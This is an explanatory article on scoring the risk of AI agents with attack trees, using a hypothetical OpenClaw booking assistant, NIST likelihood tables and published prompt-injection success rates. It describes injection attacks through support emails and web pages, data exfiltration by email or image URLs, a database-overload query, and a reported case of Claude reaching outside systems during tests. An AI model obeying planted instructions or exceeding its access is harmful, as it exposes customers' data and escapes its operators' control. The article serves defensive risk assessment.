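# Scoring the risk of AI agents with attack trees: likelihood, impact, and the min and max rules

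## What is scored: an agent, an outcome and an attack tree

Attack-tree risk scoring ranks the harmful outcomes that a computer system could suffer or cause. An analyst picks an outcome, draws a diagram of the steps that could lead to it, rates how likely each step is to succeed, and combines those ratings into a single likelihood. The risk score is that likelihood multiplied by a rating of how bad the outcome would be. Security engineers have used attack trees on ordinary software for decades. In 2026 researchers published such risk scores for systems built around AI agents, including a software developer's personal assistant and a healthcare assistant.

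### Agents, and why text can act as an instruction

An AI agent is a program in which a language model selects actions as well as generating text. The model receives a request and outputs the name of a tool to use, such as a web browser or a command line. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result as text. The model uses that result to select its next action, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes such systems as capable of autonomous actions that affect the real world, and as possible targets for hijacking.

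An agent can be hijacked because its model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of any email or web page as one run of text. Current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data", according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). If a web page contains a sentence telling the reader to send the customer list to some address, the model may treat it as information about the page or as an order. Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that an agent reads so that the agent follows them.

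In SQL injection, an older flaw, an attacker types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, government experts warn that defenders may never fully remove prompt injection and should look for ways to reduce its impact.

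The possible impact of an attack depends on the agent's tools. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) is a method for scoring the risks of a particular agent in a particular setting. It compares prompt injection to smuggling code into a running program, because the planted instructions can use whatever powers the agent already has. A chatbot without tools can give its user a misleading answer, while an agent with a command line and a mailbox can copy files and email them to a stranger.

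### The OpenClaw deployment

Van hamme and colleagues apply their method to OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal assistant that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, sends its prompts to a language model and receives instructions through a messaging app. They model a hypothetical deployment based on OpenClaw's documented tools and default settings. In it, a solo developer runs an online booking platform for business customers and uses the assistant for daily tasks. Over Telegram, the developer might ask it to check the latest sign-ups, find out why a customer is seeing errors, or deploy a fix.

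The assistant can run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), read and change files, control a web browser, send messages and keep notes in long-term memory. A plugin lets it read and answer customer support email. It also queries the live PostgreSQL database, which holds customers' personal details, bookings and invoices. The website, payment system and reporting dashboard all use the same database. A file in the assistant's workspace contains the database password and the keys to outside services.

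Two settings increase the exposure. The agent runs its tool calls without asking the developer to confirm them, and the sandbox, an isolated container that would restrict its shell commands, is off. According to OpenClaw's *Security* documentation, an agent with the message tool can also send messages across conversations and messaging services by default. So the agent reads mail that strangers can send to the support address, and it can also open the customer database and send mail.

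### Threat source, impact, likelihood and control

A threat source is the person, group or accident that starts a harmful event. Van hamme and colleagues keep four for this deployment: a malicious customer with low technical skill, a competitor with moderate skill, an opportunistic outsider with low to moderate skill, and accident. They drop any source that lacks a credible motive or a way in. They include accident because the agent can do damage without an attacker. For example, if the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days and it leaves the "unpaid" condition out of its database command, it will cancel the paid bookings from that period as well.

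Impact is the size of the harm if the event happens, and likelihood is how probable the event is. MATRA was inspired by the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) from NIST, the US standards institute. Under that guide, assessors estimate likelihood by combining the chance that the event begins with the chance that it then does harm. They are also expected to state a period, such as the next six months. Van hamme and colleagues don't state one. Because they have already filtered for motive and access, a "high" likelihood in their tables is more naturally read as meaning that an attempt would probably succeed than as a forecast that somebody will try.

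A control is a technical or organisational safeguard against such an event. Examples are the sandbox and a database account that can read records but not change them.

### What an attack tree looks like

An attack tree breaks a harmful outcome, the root, into the steps that could lead to it, the leaves. Each leaf is an attack step, a single concrete action or event in the system, which MATRA calls an attack vector. The nodes between the root and the leaves are either AND nodes, where every branch below must succeed, or OR nodes, where any one branch is enough. The alternative branches below an OR node are called routes.

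A small tree for the booking platform, with four leaves, looks like this:

- **Root: customer records reach an outsider.** AND node: both branches below must succeed.
  - **The agent follows the attacker's instructions.** OR node: either route is enough.
    - Leaf 1: the attacker hides instructions in a support email.
    - Leaf 2: the attacker hides instructions in a web page that the agent opens.
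  - **The records leave the system.** OR node: either route is enough.
    - Leaf 3: the agent emails the records to the attacker.
    - Leaf 4: the agent writes the records into the web address of an image in its Telegram reply, and the Telegram app, fetching the image automatically, delivers them to the attacker's server.

Any leaf from the upper branch combined with any leaf from the lower branch completes the attack, so there are four combinations. An attacker who plants instructions but cannot get the records out has not achieved the goal at the root.

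The root gets the impact score because only the root describes the completed harm. The nodes below it get likelihood scores. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) presents another attack-tree method for systems built on language models and divides the scores in the same way.

The best-known early account of these diagrams is Bruce Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999), which uses opening a safe as the root. A thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange beforehand for the safe to be installed badly. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which is an AND node because the thief must listen in and the owner must also say the combination aloud.

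Schneier marked each leaf "possible" or "impossible" and passed the marks upward. An OR node is possible if any branch below it is, and an AND node is possible only if all of them are. If "impossible" is the lower value and "possible" the higher, this is the min–max rule, which takes the lowest value at each AND node and the highest at each OR node. The 2026 assessments of AI agents use more than two values.

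The rules for combining values depend on the quantity being scored. When Schneier put prices on the leaves, an OR node took the price of its cheapest branch, but an AND node took the sum, since the thief has to pay for every step. He also used the prices to test countermeasures. In one version of the tree, the cheapest attack was a $20,000 bribe to someone who knew the combination. Paying that person more might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the price of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, because the thief could use another route.

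Schneier argued that a tree is of little use without knowledge of the attacker, whose skill, money and access determine which branches matter. On the booking platform, the malicious customer works through the support mailbox, so leaf 1 is the one to worry about. A competitor might also plant text on a web page.

### From assets to trees in MATRA

MATRA works backwards from what the system's owner stands to lose. The assessor first collects documentation, code and settings and draws a data flow diagram. This diagram shows the programs, data stores and outside parties, and marks where information crosses from less trusted to more trusted areas. The assessor then uses it to list the assets. The OpenClaw deployment has seven: the credentials, the messaging accounts, the workspace files, the agent's memory, the agent application, the production database, and the platform's end users, whom an attacker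 could deceive through the developer's channels.

The owner then rates how badly the business would suffer if a given threat source damaged an asset's confidentiality (only the right people see it), integrity (it stays correct) or availability (it is there when needed). Low means limited harm and a quick recovery, moderate means noticeable harm that takes effort to repair, and high means major disruption or loss with a long or impossible recovery. Ratings can differ by threat source; for example, database corruption rates high if an attacker causes it and moderate if it happens by accident. The assessor uses these answers to write impact scenarios, each naming one harm to one asset, and gives each scenario the highest rating that any threat source received. The OpenClaw deployment has nine impact scenarios.

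| Scenario | Asset | Harmful outcome | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS1 | Credentials | An attacker obtains the keys to outside services | High |
| IS2 | Messaging accounts | The agent sends unauthorised messages to customers or contacts | High |
| IS3 | Workspace files | Source code or secrets leak | High |
| IS4 | Agent memory | An attacker plants material in long-term memory | Moderate |
| IS5 | Database | Heavy queries halt bookings and payments | High |
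| IS6 | Database | Customers' personal data and bookings leave the system | High |
| IS7 | Agent application | A changed setting weakens security controls | High |
| IS8 | Database | Booking or invoice records become wrong | High |
| IS9 | End users | Customers receive phishing messages from the agent | High |

Eight of the nine are rated high impact, so their ranking depends mostly on likelihood, which comes from the attack trees.

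Each scenario is the root of its own attack tree. The root splits into two objectives, and the harm occurs only if both are achieved. For a leak, the attacker must manipulate the model's behaviour and get the data out. For corrupted records, the second objective is an unauthorised action, and for an outage, it is excessive use of resources. Accidents follow the same pattern, with an unprompted model error in place of manipulation. Under each objective, the assessor lists techniques from public catalogues of known attacks, such as those of the security organisations OWASP and MITRE, and then the steps by which each technique could work in the system being assessed. The assessor leaves out steps that the system's architecture makes impossible.

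Van hamme and colleagues concede that a tree is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues allow. An attack route nobody thought of has no rating, so it cannot raise the score. Schneier's remedy was to have someone else add to the tree and to repeat this, over several months if necessary.

In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) start their healthcare assessment from the attacker's goals. They model an assistant with a web interface, stored patient records, an agent that plans and routes each query, outside services such as translation, and a language model. They draw a tree for each of three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and disrupting access. For every threat, they record the preconditions, how the attack unfolds and the resulting harm. In one example, an attacker hides an instruction in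 an outside knowledge base, the system accepts the text without cleaning it, and the model recommends a drug that the patient should not take. Nagaraja and Bahsi score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. Like MATRA, they take the likelihood from the most feasible path to the harm, but they rate the path as a whole, while MATRA rates each step.

### What kind of number comes out

Ratings such as low, moderate and high are levels, which are ordered but have no defined distance between them. NIST distinguishes three kinds of assessment by the values they use. Quantitative assessments use numbers that keep their meaning and proportions outside the assessment, such as a yearly probability or a loss in dollars. Qualitative assessments use named categories. Semi-quantitative assessments use bins or numbered scales whose values have meaning only within the assessment.

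Numerical scores allow comparisons of cost and benefit, but they lose much of their rigour when they rest on hidden subjective judgements. Categories are easy to explain to decision makers, but they provide few grades for ranking, and experts may apply them differently unless someone has defined each grade carefully. Van hamme and colleagues describe their demonstration as semi-quantitative, so a MATRA score of 6 ranks above a score of 3 but does not imply twice the danger.

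In its handbook, NIST lets each organisation choose how to combine the ratings, because organisations differ in how much risk they tolerate and how much weight they give each factor. For the two estimates that make up the likelihood of a single event, NIST lists the maximum, the minimum and a weighted average as possible rules, and asks only that assessors state which they chose. An assessment can therefore follow NIST and still use a different rule from MATRA's. NIST mentions attack trees in a footnote, as one technique for linking events into scenarios.

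Each attack step gets a likelihood rating. An AND node takes the lowest rating among its children, and an OR node takes the highest. The risk score is the likelihood at the root multiplied by the impact.

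## Rating a single attack step

MATRA derives the likelihood of an attack step from three ratings: the threat source's capability, the skill the step requires, and the chance that the step succeeds despite existing controls. Each rating is low, moderate or high. Two lookup tables combine them, so assessors who agree on the three ratings get the same likelihood.

### Capability fit

The assessor looks up how well the attacker's capability matches the skill that the step requires. The result is the capability fit.

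| Attacker's capability | Step requires low skill | Step requires moderate skill | Step requires high skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| High | High | High | High |

Fit is high when the attacker has at least the skill the step requires. It drops to moderate if the attacker is one level short and to low if two levels short. Extra skill makes no difference, so an expert and a novice both have high fit for a step that anyone can do.

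In MATRA, capability fit affects only the chance that an attempt succeeds. In NIST's guide, capability affects whether an attack begins, because NIST assumes that adversaries who know they lack the skill for an attack will not attempt it. NIST also lets assessors count capability towards the chance that an attack causes harm once it has begun.

### From capability fit to likelihood

The assessor then combines capability fit with the residual success likelihood, which is the chance of success that remains with the controls in place.

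| Capability fit | Low residual likelihood | Moderate residual likelihood | High residual likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

This combination table is equivalent to adding the two ratings, with low as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3. A total of 2 or 3 gives low, 4 gives moderate, and 5 or 6 gives high. Each result fills three of the nine cells.

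Van hamme and colleagues describe an attack on the booking platform in which a competitor hides an instruction in a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. The instruction makes the agent run a query that pairs every booking with every other booking, which overloads the database and stops bookings and payments. One step in this attack is planting the instruction. The competitor has moderate capability. Suppose that wording an instruction the model will obey takes moderate skill, so the capability fit is high. Van hamme and colleagues find no control that applies to the injection steps, so the residual likelihood and the likelihood of the step are also high.

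If the same step took high skill, the competitor's fit would fall to moderate, but the combination table would still give a high likelihood because no control is in the way. The skill requirement can change the rating for the malicious customer, who has low capability. A high-skill injection would give the customer low fit and a moderate likelihood. A moderate-skill injection would give moderate fit and a high likelihood, even though the customer lacks the required skill.

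### Rating a step without a lookup table

Nagaraja and Bahsi judge the likelihood of an attack on their healthcare assistant by how much the attacker must know about the organisation's procedures, such as clinical workflows, and how technically complex the attack is. Prompt injection requires little of this knowledge and has low technical complexity, so it gets 4 out of 5. Tampering with the agent's task routing requires detailed knowledge of clinical workflows and access to internal messages, so it gets 2 or 3.

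They give no rule for turning the two factors into a score, and the scores do not follow from the factors alone. Intercepting a patient's web traffic requires low knowledge, has medium complexity, and scores 3. Hijacking a session is more demanding because it requires medium knowledge at the same complexity, yet it scores 3 or 4. They explain that an insider who knows how long login tokens last could hijack a session more easily, whereas being an insider gives no advantage in interception. Insider access is effectively a third factor, but their table has no column for it. The table has no column for controls either, but the score definitions account for them. For example, a 4 means that known techniques exist and moderate mitigations are present.

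*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* scores each leaf with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating software flaws. The score depends on the exposed attack surface, the complexity of the attack, the privileges needed and whether a user has to do something. The leaf takes its values from a comparable published flaw where one exists. For attacks specific to language models with no such match, the assessor states the assumptions behind the values. None of the four factors describes the attacker, so a leaf gets the same score whether a customer or a competitor attempts it. The paper acknowledges Bahar and Wazan's finding that CVSS scores vary too little to separate individual attacks on language models, so it compares whole attack paths.

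### Results above the lower rating

MATRA publishes its rules, so anyone can test them. Suppose a step succeeds only if the attacker has the necessary skill and the controls fail. The step cannot be more likely to succeed than either condition is to hold, because both hold every time it succeeds. If the controls fail 90% of the time but the attacker is skilled enough only 50% of the time, the step can succeed at most 50% of the time.

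Four of the nine cells in the combination table break this limit. Moderate and high give high, and low and high give moderate, in either order. So when attacker fit is high, the likelihood is never below moderate, however strong the control. For example, a step that the least skilled customer could carry out is still rated moderate even if a filter stops almost every attempt.

The table makes sense if capability fit is read as an adjustment to the residual likelihood. Moderate fit leaves the residual likelihood unchanged, high fit raises it by one level unless it is already at the top level, and low fit lowers it by one. A skilled attacker should get past a control more often than a less skilled one. But moderate fit means that the attacker is one level short of the required skill, so under this reading assessors would have to rate every control against an attacker who is not quite able to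 carry out the step. If they rate it against a competent attacker instead, the table counts the attacker's competence twice.

### NIST's overall likelihood table

The guide that inspired MATRA has a similar table, labelled G-5, with five levels instead of three. Its rows give the likelihood that an event begins, and its columns give the likelihood that it does harm once it has begun.

| Event begins | Harm very high | Harm high | Harm moderate | Harm low | Harm very low |
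|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Very high | High | Moderate | Low |
| High | Very high | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Low | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low | Very low |
| Very low | Low | Low | Low | Very low | Very low |

In 14 of the table's 25 cells, the overall likelihood is higher than the lower of the two inputs. In seven of those cells, harm from the event is rated more likely than the event itself. The table behaves much like an average: if the levels are numbered 0 to 4, 21 cells match the average of the two inputs, rounded down.

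On NIST's scale for accidents, a moderate likelihood can mean 1 to 10 occurrences a year, and a high one 10 to 100. If errors happen 1 to 10 times a year and nearly all of them do harm, there can be at most 10 harmful errors a year, which is still moderate. G-5 nevertheless combines moderate with very high to give high.

Table G-5 is still in use. NIST listed the 2012 guide as final in a publications list updated in February 2026, and *CISAF* (2025), a risk assessment framework for academic and research computing systems, takes its overall likelihood from the table. *CISAF* assigns a low chance of success to attack steps that must cross strong barriers, such as the isolation between virtual machines. If attackers are highly likely to try such a step anyway, its overall likelihood under G-5 is moderate.

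NIST doesn't require assessors to use G-5. Besides the maximum, the minimum and a weighted average, its guide suggests two rules that drop one of the inputs. Assessors may use only the likelihood that the event begins, on the assumption that harm will follow, or only the likelihood of harm, on the assumption that adversaries will make the attempt. The choice makes a large difference. Take an event with a moderate likelihood of beginning and a very high likelihood of doing harm once it begins:

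| Rule | Overall likelihood |
|---|---|
| Maximum | Very high |
| Minimum | Moderate |
| Beginning only | Moderate |
| Harm only | Very high |
| Equal-weight average, 100-point scale | Moderate |
| Equal-weight average, 10-point scale | Closest to high |
| G-5 | High |

The average appears twice because NIST provides two numerical scales. On the 100-point scale, moderate covers 21 to 79 and very high covers 96 to 100, so their midpoints average 74, which is still moderate. On the 10-point scale, moderate is 5, high is 8 and very high is 10, so moderate and very high average 7.5, which is closest to high.

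Averaging factor scores can hide the absence of a condition the attack needs. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), an assessment of attacks on assistants built on language models, averages six factors and classes any score from 2.4 to the maximum of 3.0 as very likely. Five factors at 3 and one at 0 average 2.5. If the attack could not work without the factor that scored 0, the method would class an impossible attack as very likely.

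### The dispute over G-5

Jack Jones, who created the FAIR method for estimating security risk in numbers, objects to the guide's G-5 in the FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30*. His example is a website facing denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site with traffic until it fails. Experts rate the likelihood of an attack as moderate. Because the network is old, they rate the likelihood that an attack would cause an outage as very high. G-5 combines these ratings into a high likelihood of an outage. Jones argues that outages caused by attacks cannot be more likely than the attacks themselves.

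Jones proposes rebuilding the table from NIST's 100-point ranges. For each cell, the analyst multiplies the minimums of the two input ranges, does the same with the maximums, and finds the level that contains the midpoint of the two products. In the website example, the products are about 20% and 79% and their midpoint is about 50%, so the likelihood of an outage is moderate. Across the whole table, this method gives the lower of the two inputs in 23 of the 25 cells. The exceptions are high with high, which becomes moderate, and low with low, which becomes very low.

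A footnote in the guide offers a possible defence: NIST's likelihood is a "likelihood score" that assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgement, not a likelihood in the strict statistical sense. Jones anticipated this reply, noting that people estimate probabilities the same way and that NIST's scale from 0 to 100 looks like a scale of percentages. If "moderate" means one thing for attacks and another for outages, NIST should define both meanings, because otherwise a practitioner could not explain the result to a manager.

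A reader named Richard Goyette defended NIST in the comments, and Jones replied in the FAIR Institute's *Examining a Defense of NIST 800-30*. By Jones's account, Goyette argued that a method using strict likelihood alone would get some cases wrong, and that a practitioner would use "gut feel" to weigh factors such as shielding and the attackers' capabilities. Jones answered that experts weigh the same factors when they estimate a probability, and can express their uncertainty with a wider range. Goyette also objected that Jones's criticism assumes a dependency between the rows and columns of G-5. Jones agreed that it does, and asked what purpose the table would serve without one.

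Jones is right that many of G-5's labels are too high, but the footnote's defenders have a better case on ranking. If the 25 cells are sorted by Jones's midpoints, every cell at a higher G-5 level has a larger midpoint than every cell at a lower level. G-5 can therefore rank events sensibly, but it becomes misleading when a reader compares an overall likelihood with the likelihood of an attack, or with a rating produced by another rule.

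Jones also complains that the ratings have no time frame, so a high likelihood could refer to this week or to a lifetime. This is true of NIST's scale for attacks, which uses phrases such as "highly likely". But the scale for accidents includes yearly frequencies, and the guide expects assessors to state a period. The FAIR Institute's *How to Think About Likelihood, Probability and Frequency* explains why frequencies help with common events. A large company that loses about 25 laptops a year can budget for them, but knowing that the chance of losing at least one is 100% would not help it much.

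### The cap on accidental events

An accident has no attacker and therefore no capability fit, so MATRA has the assessor rate its inherent likelihood instead, which is how likely the accident is to occur. The result can never exceed this rating.

Van hamme and colleagues apply the rule to an agent that leaves the "unpaid" condition out of a command and cancels paid bookings. They give such a model error a moderate inherent likelihood. No control reduces it, so the residual likelihood is high, and the result stays moderate. An attack step with moderate capability fit and high residual likelihood would get a high rating.

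The harm also requires the faulty command to change the database. This step is rated high by default because the agent can write to every record. A read-only database account lowers the residual likelihood to low. Van hamme and colleagues also lower the step to low, whereas the combination table would have given moderate. In both cases, the rule for accidents gives the lower of the two ratings.

### Using one rule throughout

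The difference in rules affects the published ranking. Van hamme and colleagues give the outage caused by a competitor a high likelihood and a risk score of 9. Accidental corruption of the booking records gets a moderate likelihood and a score of 6. The impact is high for both, so the difference comes entirely from likelihood. Applying one rule to both cases removes it:

| Rule | Outage caused by a competitor | Records corrupted by accident |
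|---|---|---|
| As published | High likelihood, score 9 | Moderate likelihood, score 6 |
| Combination table for both | High likelihood, score 9 | High likelihood, score 9 |
| Lower rating for both | Moderate likelihood, score 6 | Moderate likelihood, score 6 |

The outage score in the last row depends on the competitor's capability fit for the expensive database queries, which can be inferred from the published results. When Van hamme and colleagues add limits on these queries, the residual likelihood falls to low, and so does the likelihood of the query steps. The combination table gives a low rating here only if the competitor's fit is moderate, since high fit with low residual likelihood would give moderate. If the combined rating were always the lower of the two, moderate fit would hold the query steps at moderate even without the limits. If the fit was high, the published low rating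 does not follow from the table.

Taking the lower rating throughout would reduce four cells of the combination table by one level each and leave the accident ratings unchanged. Strong controls would also lower ratings more, because a low residual likelihood would always produce a low result. Using the combination table throughout would instead raise some accident ratings. With the read-only account, the score for corrupted records would fall from 9 to 6, whereas the published scores fall from 6 to 3.

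Taking the lower rating is better if both conditions are necessary, but it separates steps less well. It puts five of the nine combinations in low, three in moderate and one in high. A step with low fit gets the same rating whether it has no effective control or a strong one. An owner who wants finer grades or a more cautious result could reasonably keep the combination table, as long as they also use it to rate accidents.

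## Estimating the likelihood that remains after controls

MATRA's rules for attackers and for accidents both use a residual success likelihood, so an error in that rating can affect any step in the tree. An assessor can take the rating from expert judgement, calculate it from the estimated effectiveness of each control, or measure it by attacking the system and counting the successes.

### Expert judgement

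Van hamme and colleagues rate a step's residual likelihood high if no control applies to it, and lower if an effective control does. They apply this rule to the ways customer records could leave the booking platform. If the developer turns on the sandbox and removes its network access, the rating for uploading the records with a shell command falls from high to low. The rating for email stays high because OpenClaw's message tool runs outside the sandbox. A link in the agent's Telegram reply is rated moderate because the developer has to click it before any data leaves. This required click lowers the chance of success as a control would, although nobody added it as a safeguard.

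Van hamme and colleagues limit the subjectivity of these ratings by using only three levels and showing the rating of each node, so a reviewer can challenge any of them. They suggest that data from security tests or operating logs could improve the ratings. Judgement is most reliable for a control that blocks an attack route either completely or not at all. For example, a sandbox with no network connection blocks an upload however persuasive the planted instruction is. A filter that looks for suspicious text is harder to judge because it stops some attempts and misses others.

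Defences against prompt injection also stop only some attempts. As evidence, Van hamme and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues on attacks that adapt to a defence. They keep the likelihood of the injection steps at high. But a defence that stops only some attempts might let through 1% of them or 90%.

The assistant in the deployment runs on Claude, a family of language models from Anthropic, which tests its models for resistance to injection. The attack trees do not list this resistance as a control, although it works as one. Omitting it is cautious, but the rating then stays the same even if the developer switches to a model that is much easier or harder to hijack.

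### Multiplying by a control's effectiveness

A second method treats each control as a fraction:

residual likelihood = likelihood without the control × (1 − effectiveness)

If an attack would succeed 40% of the time and a filter stops 90% of those successes, the residual likelihood is 4%. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, extend this to several controls by multiplying the initial likelihood by (1 − effectiveness) for each control. A second control that stops half of what the filter misses would reduce the 4% to 2%. They estimate effectiveness separately for each threat, since a sandbox may stop unexpected code but do nothing about a misleading email. They also use the risk estimates only for actions that fixed rules already permit, so an optimistic estimate cannot authorise a forbidden action.

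The formula needs probabilities, so a rating such as "moderate" has to be converted to one before it can be multiplied by 0.1. The starting likelihood is also hard to establish, because testers rarely see an agent with every defence removed. If they measured the 40% with the filter already running, multiplying by 0.1 would count the filter's effect twice.

Effectiveness also depends on whether the control is on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Suppose a network block stops 99% of attempts when it works, but configuration errors disable it in 5% of deployments. It then misses 1% of attempts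 in 95% of deployments and all attempts in the other 5%, an average of about 6%. An assessor who used the 99% figure would understate the residual likelihood by a factor of about six.

Tripathi and colleagues built software that checks each action before an agent carries it out. In their evaluation, it intervened on 94.8% of the events that violated policy, and the agents still completed 86.9% of their tasks. An assessor could use 5.2% as the share of violations that gets through, but only for a mix of violations similar to the one in the evaluation.

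The software can also fail because its facts are wrong, for example when somebody has labelled a confidential document as public. Tripathi and colleagues show that the chance of allowing an unsafe action is at most the chance that the facts are wrong plus the chance that the check fails when the facts are right. If these are 3% and 1%, the limit is 4%, and better checking rules can reduce only the 1%.

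### Measured attack success rates

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that succeed, given a stated number of attempts. In *ATAG*, a method for mapping attacks on multi-agent applications, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) propose a public database of such results. Each record gives the attack, the exact model version, the type of tool the model could use, whether the tool could read or write, and the success rate.

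Recent results show why the version matters. Gray Swan, which tests AI security, ran a prompt-injection benchmark of 19 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives success rates for three models. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, takes its figures for attacks on coding agents from a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model.

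| Model | Test | Attempts | Did attackers adapt? | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Unclear | About 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Unclear | About 14% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Unclear | 0.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | Unclear | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding agent | 200 per scenario | Yes | 2.09% |
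| Claude Fable 5 | Coding agent | 200 per scenario | Yes | 0.41% |

Opus 4.6 was hijacked about 180 times as often as Mythos Preview on the same benchmark when the attacker had one attempt. Yet if the booking platform's developer switched from one model to the other, the likelihood rating of the injection steps in MATRA would stay at high.

Models can rank differently on different tests. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. On Anthropic's own safety tests for coding and computer use, however, Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. An assessor should look for a test that resembles the step being scored. A coding test is a reasonable match for the booking assistant's shell commands but a weaker one for its support mailbox.

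Results also depend on whether the attackers could revise their attacks after seeing them fail. The evidence for this comes from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get forbidden content out of a model, rather than from prompt injection. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests with four families of automated attack, and a panel of three models judged each apparent success. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, so a test that used only those would have made Opus 4.8 look nearly immune. Adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes, and the strongest broke Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the requests.

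One attack can work well even when the average success rate is low. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, reports that a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time when the user had only asked for a summary of a web page. Anthropic said the agent was behaving as designed, so the two sides disagree about what counts as a failure. The 80% comes from the most successful condition, and an assessor would also need the number of trials, since four successes in five and 400 in 500 both make 80%. The result is compatible with the low rates in the table because a benchmark averages over many scenarios, while an attacker can choose the one that works. If a deployment resembles the researcher's setup, the 80% is the more relevant figure.

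Assessors can combine test results with judgement. Tripathi and colleagues suggest this formula:

updated likelihood = (α + successes) / (α + β + trials)

Here α and β express the assessor's opinion before the test, as if it came from earlier trials with α successes and β failures. Suppose an assessor expects 5% of injections to succeed and gives that opinion the weight of 20 trials, so α is 1 and β is 19. If testers then succeed in 7 of 100 attempts, the estimate becomes 8/120, or 6.7%. With a weight of 200 trials, it would be 17/300, or 5.7%. Unlike a rating of "low", the formula shows how much the original opinion affects the estimate.

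### Repeated attempts

A malicious customer can send more than one email. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the probability that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the attacker has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

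| Chance per attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 87% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The right level for a control therefore depends on the number of attempts. If NIST's range for moderate, 21 to 79, means percentages, a 5% chance per email is below moderate for one email, moderate for 20, and above moderate for 32, where the chance reaches 81%. A level has a definite meaning only if the assessor states the number of attempts, or a period from which a reader can work it out, and MATRA's ratings include neither.

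Published rates can be ambiguous in the same way. Digital Applied gives Fable 5's rate as 0.41%, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed 56% of the time. If attackers broke 0.41% of scenarios after up to 200 attempts at each, the chance per attempt would be about 0.002%. An assessor has to know whether the percentage refers to attempts or scenarios before converting it into a level.

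Real attempts are rarely independent. If an email works on 5% of installations every time and never works on the rest, sending it 20 times to the same installation still gives a 5% chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. Repetition may have added little in the Gray Swan results for Mythos Preview. At 0.1% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 10% of the time, but the summary describes the rate at 100 attempts as near zero. If that means well below 10%, the successes probably came from a few weak spots that the same attacks hit repeatedly.

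### Layered controls

Suppose two controls protect the same step and each misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, which is 1%. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second control adds nothing and 10% still get through. The general formula is:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses, given that the first has missed

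If two controls each miss 10% of attacks, the combined miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. It depends on what share of the attacks that get past the first control also get past the second, and testing each control separately doesn't measure that share. If the second control misses half of them, the combined rate is 5%.

Tripathi and colleagues get 1% by multiplying probabilities, which assumes that the controls fail independently. But several checks in their own software use the same information about the user, the data and the tool. If a document has the wrong label, that one mistake can defeat every check that relies on the label, even if programmers wrote the checks separately.

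On the booking platform, a text filter and the model's own resistance to injection both depend on recognising a planted instruction from its wording, so an attacker who finds unusual wording may get past both. A list of permitted email recipients checks only the address. Pairing the model's resistance with the recipient list is therefore likely to give more protection than adding another text filter, even if the filter scores better in its own test. Because the model's resistance and the list protect different steps, their combined effect belongs in the calculation for the whole tree, where dependence between branches raises similar problems.

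The best evidence comes from testing the controls together. Testers run the same attacks with both controls on, let the attackers adapt to the combination, and count the attacks that succeed. Without such a test, 10% is a defensible upper estimate for the example above, and 1% is only as credible as the reasons for believing the controls fail independently.

### Detection and recovery

An alarm that rings after the agent has emailed the customer records does not make the leak less likely. It may let the developer warn customers and change passwords sooner, which reduces the harm. If an assessor lowers the residual likelihood because of such an alarm, the score will understate the likelihood of a leak.

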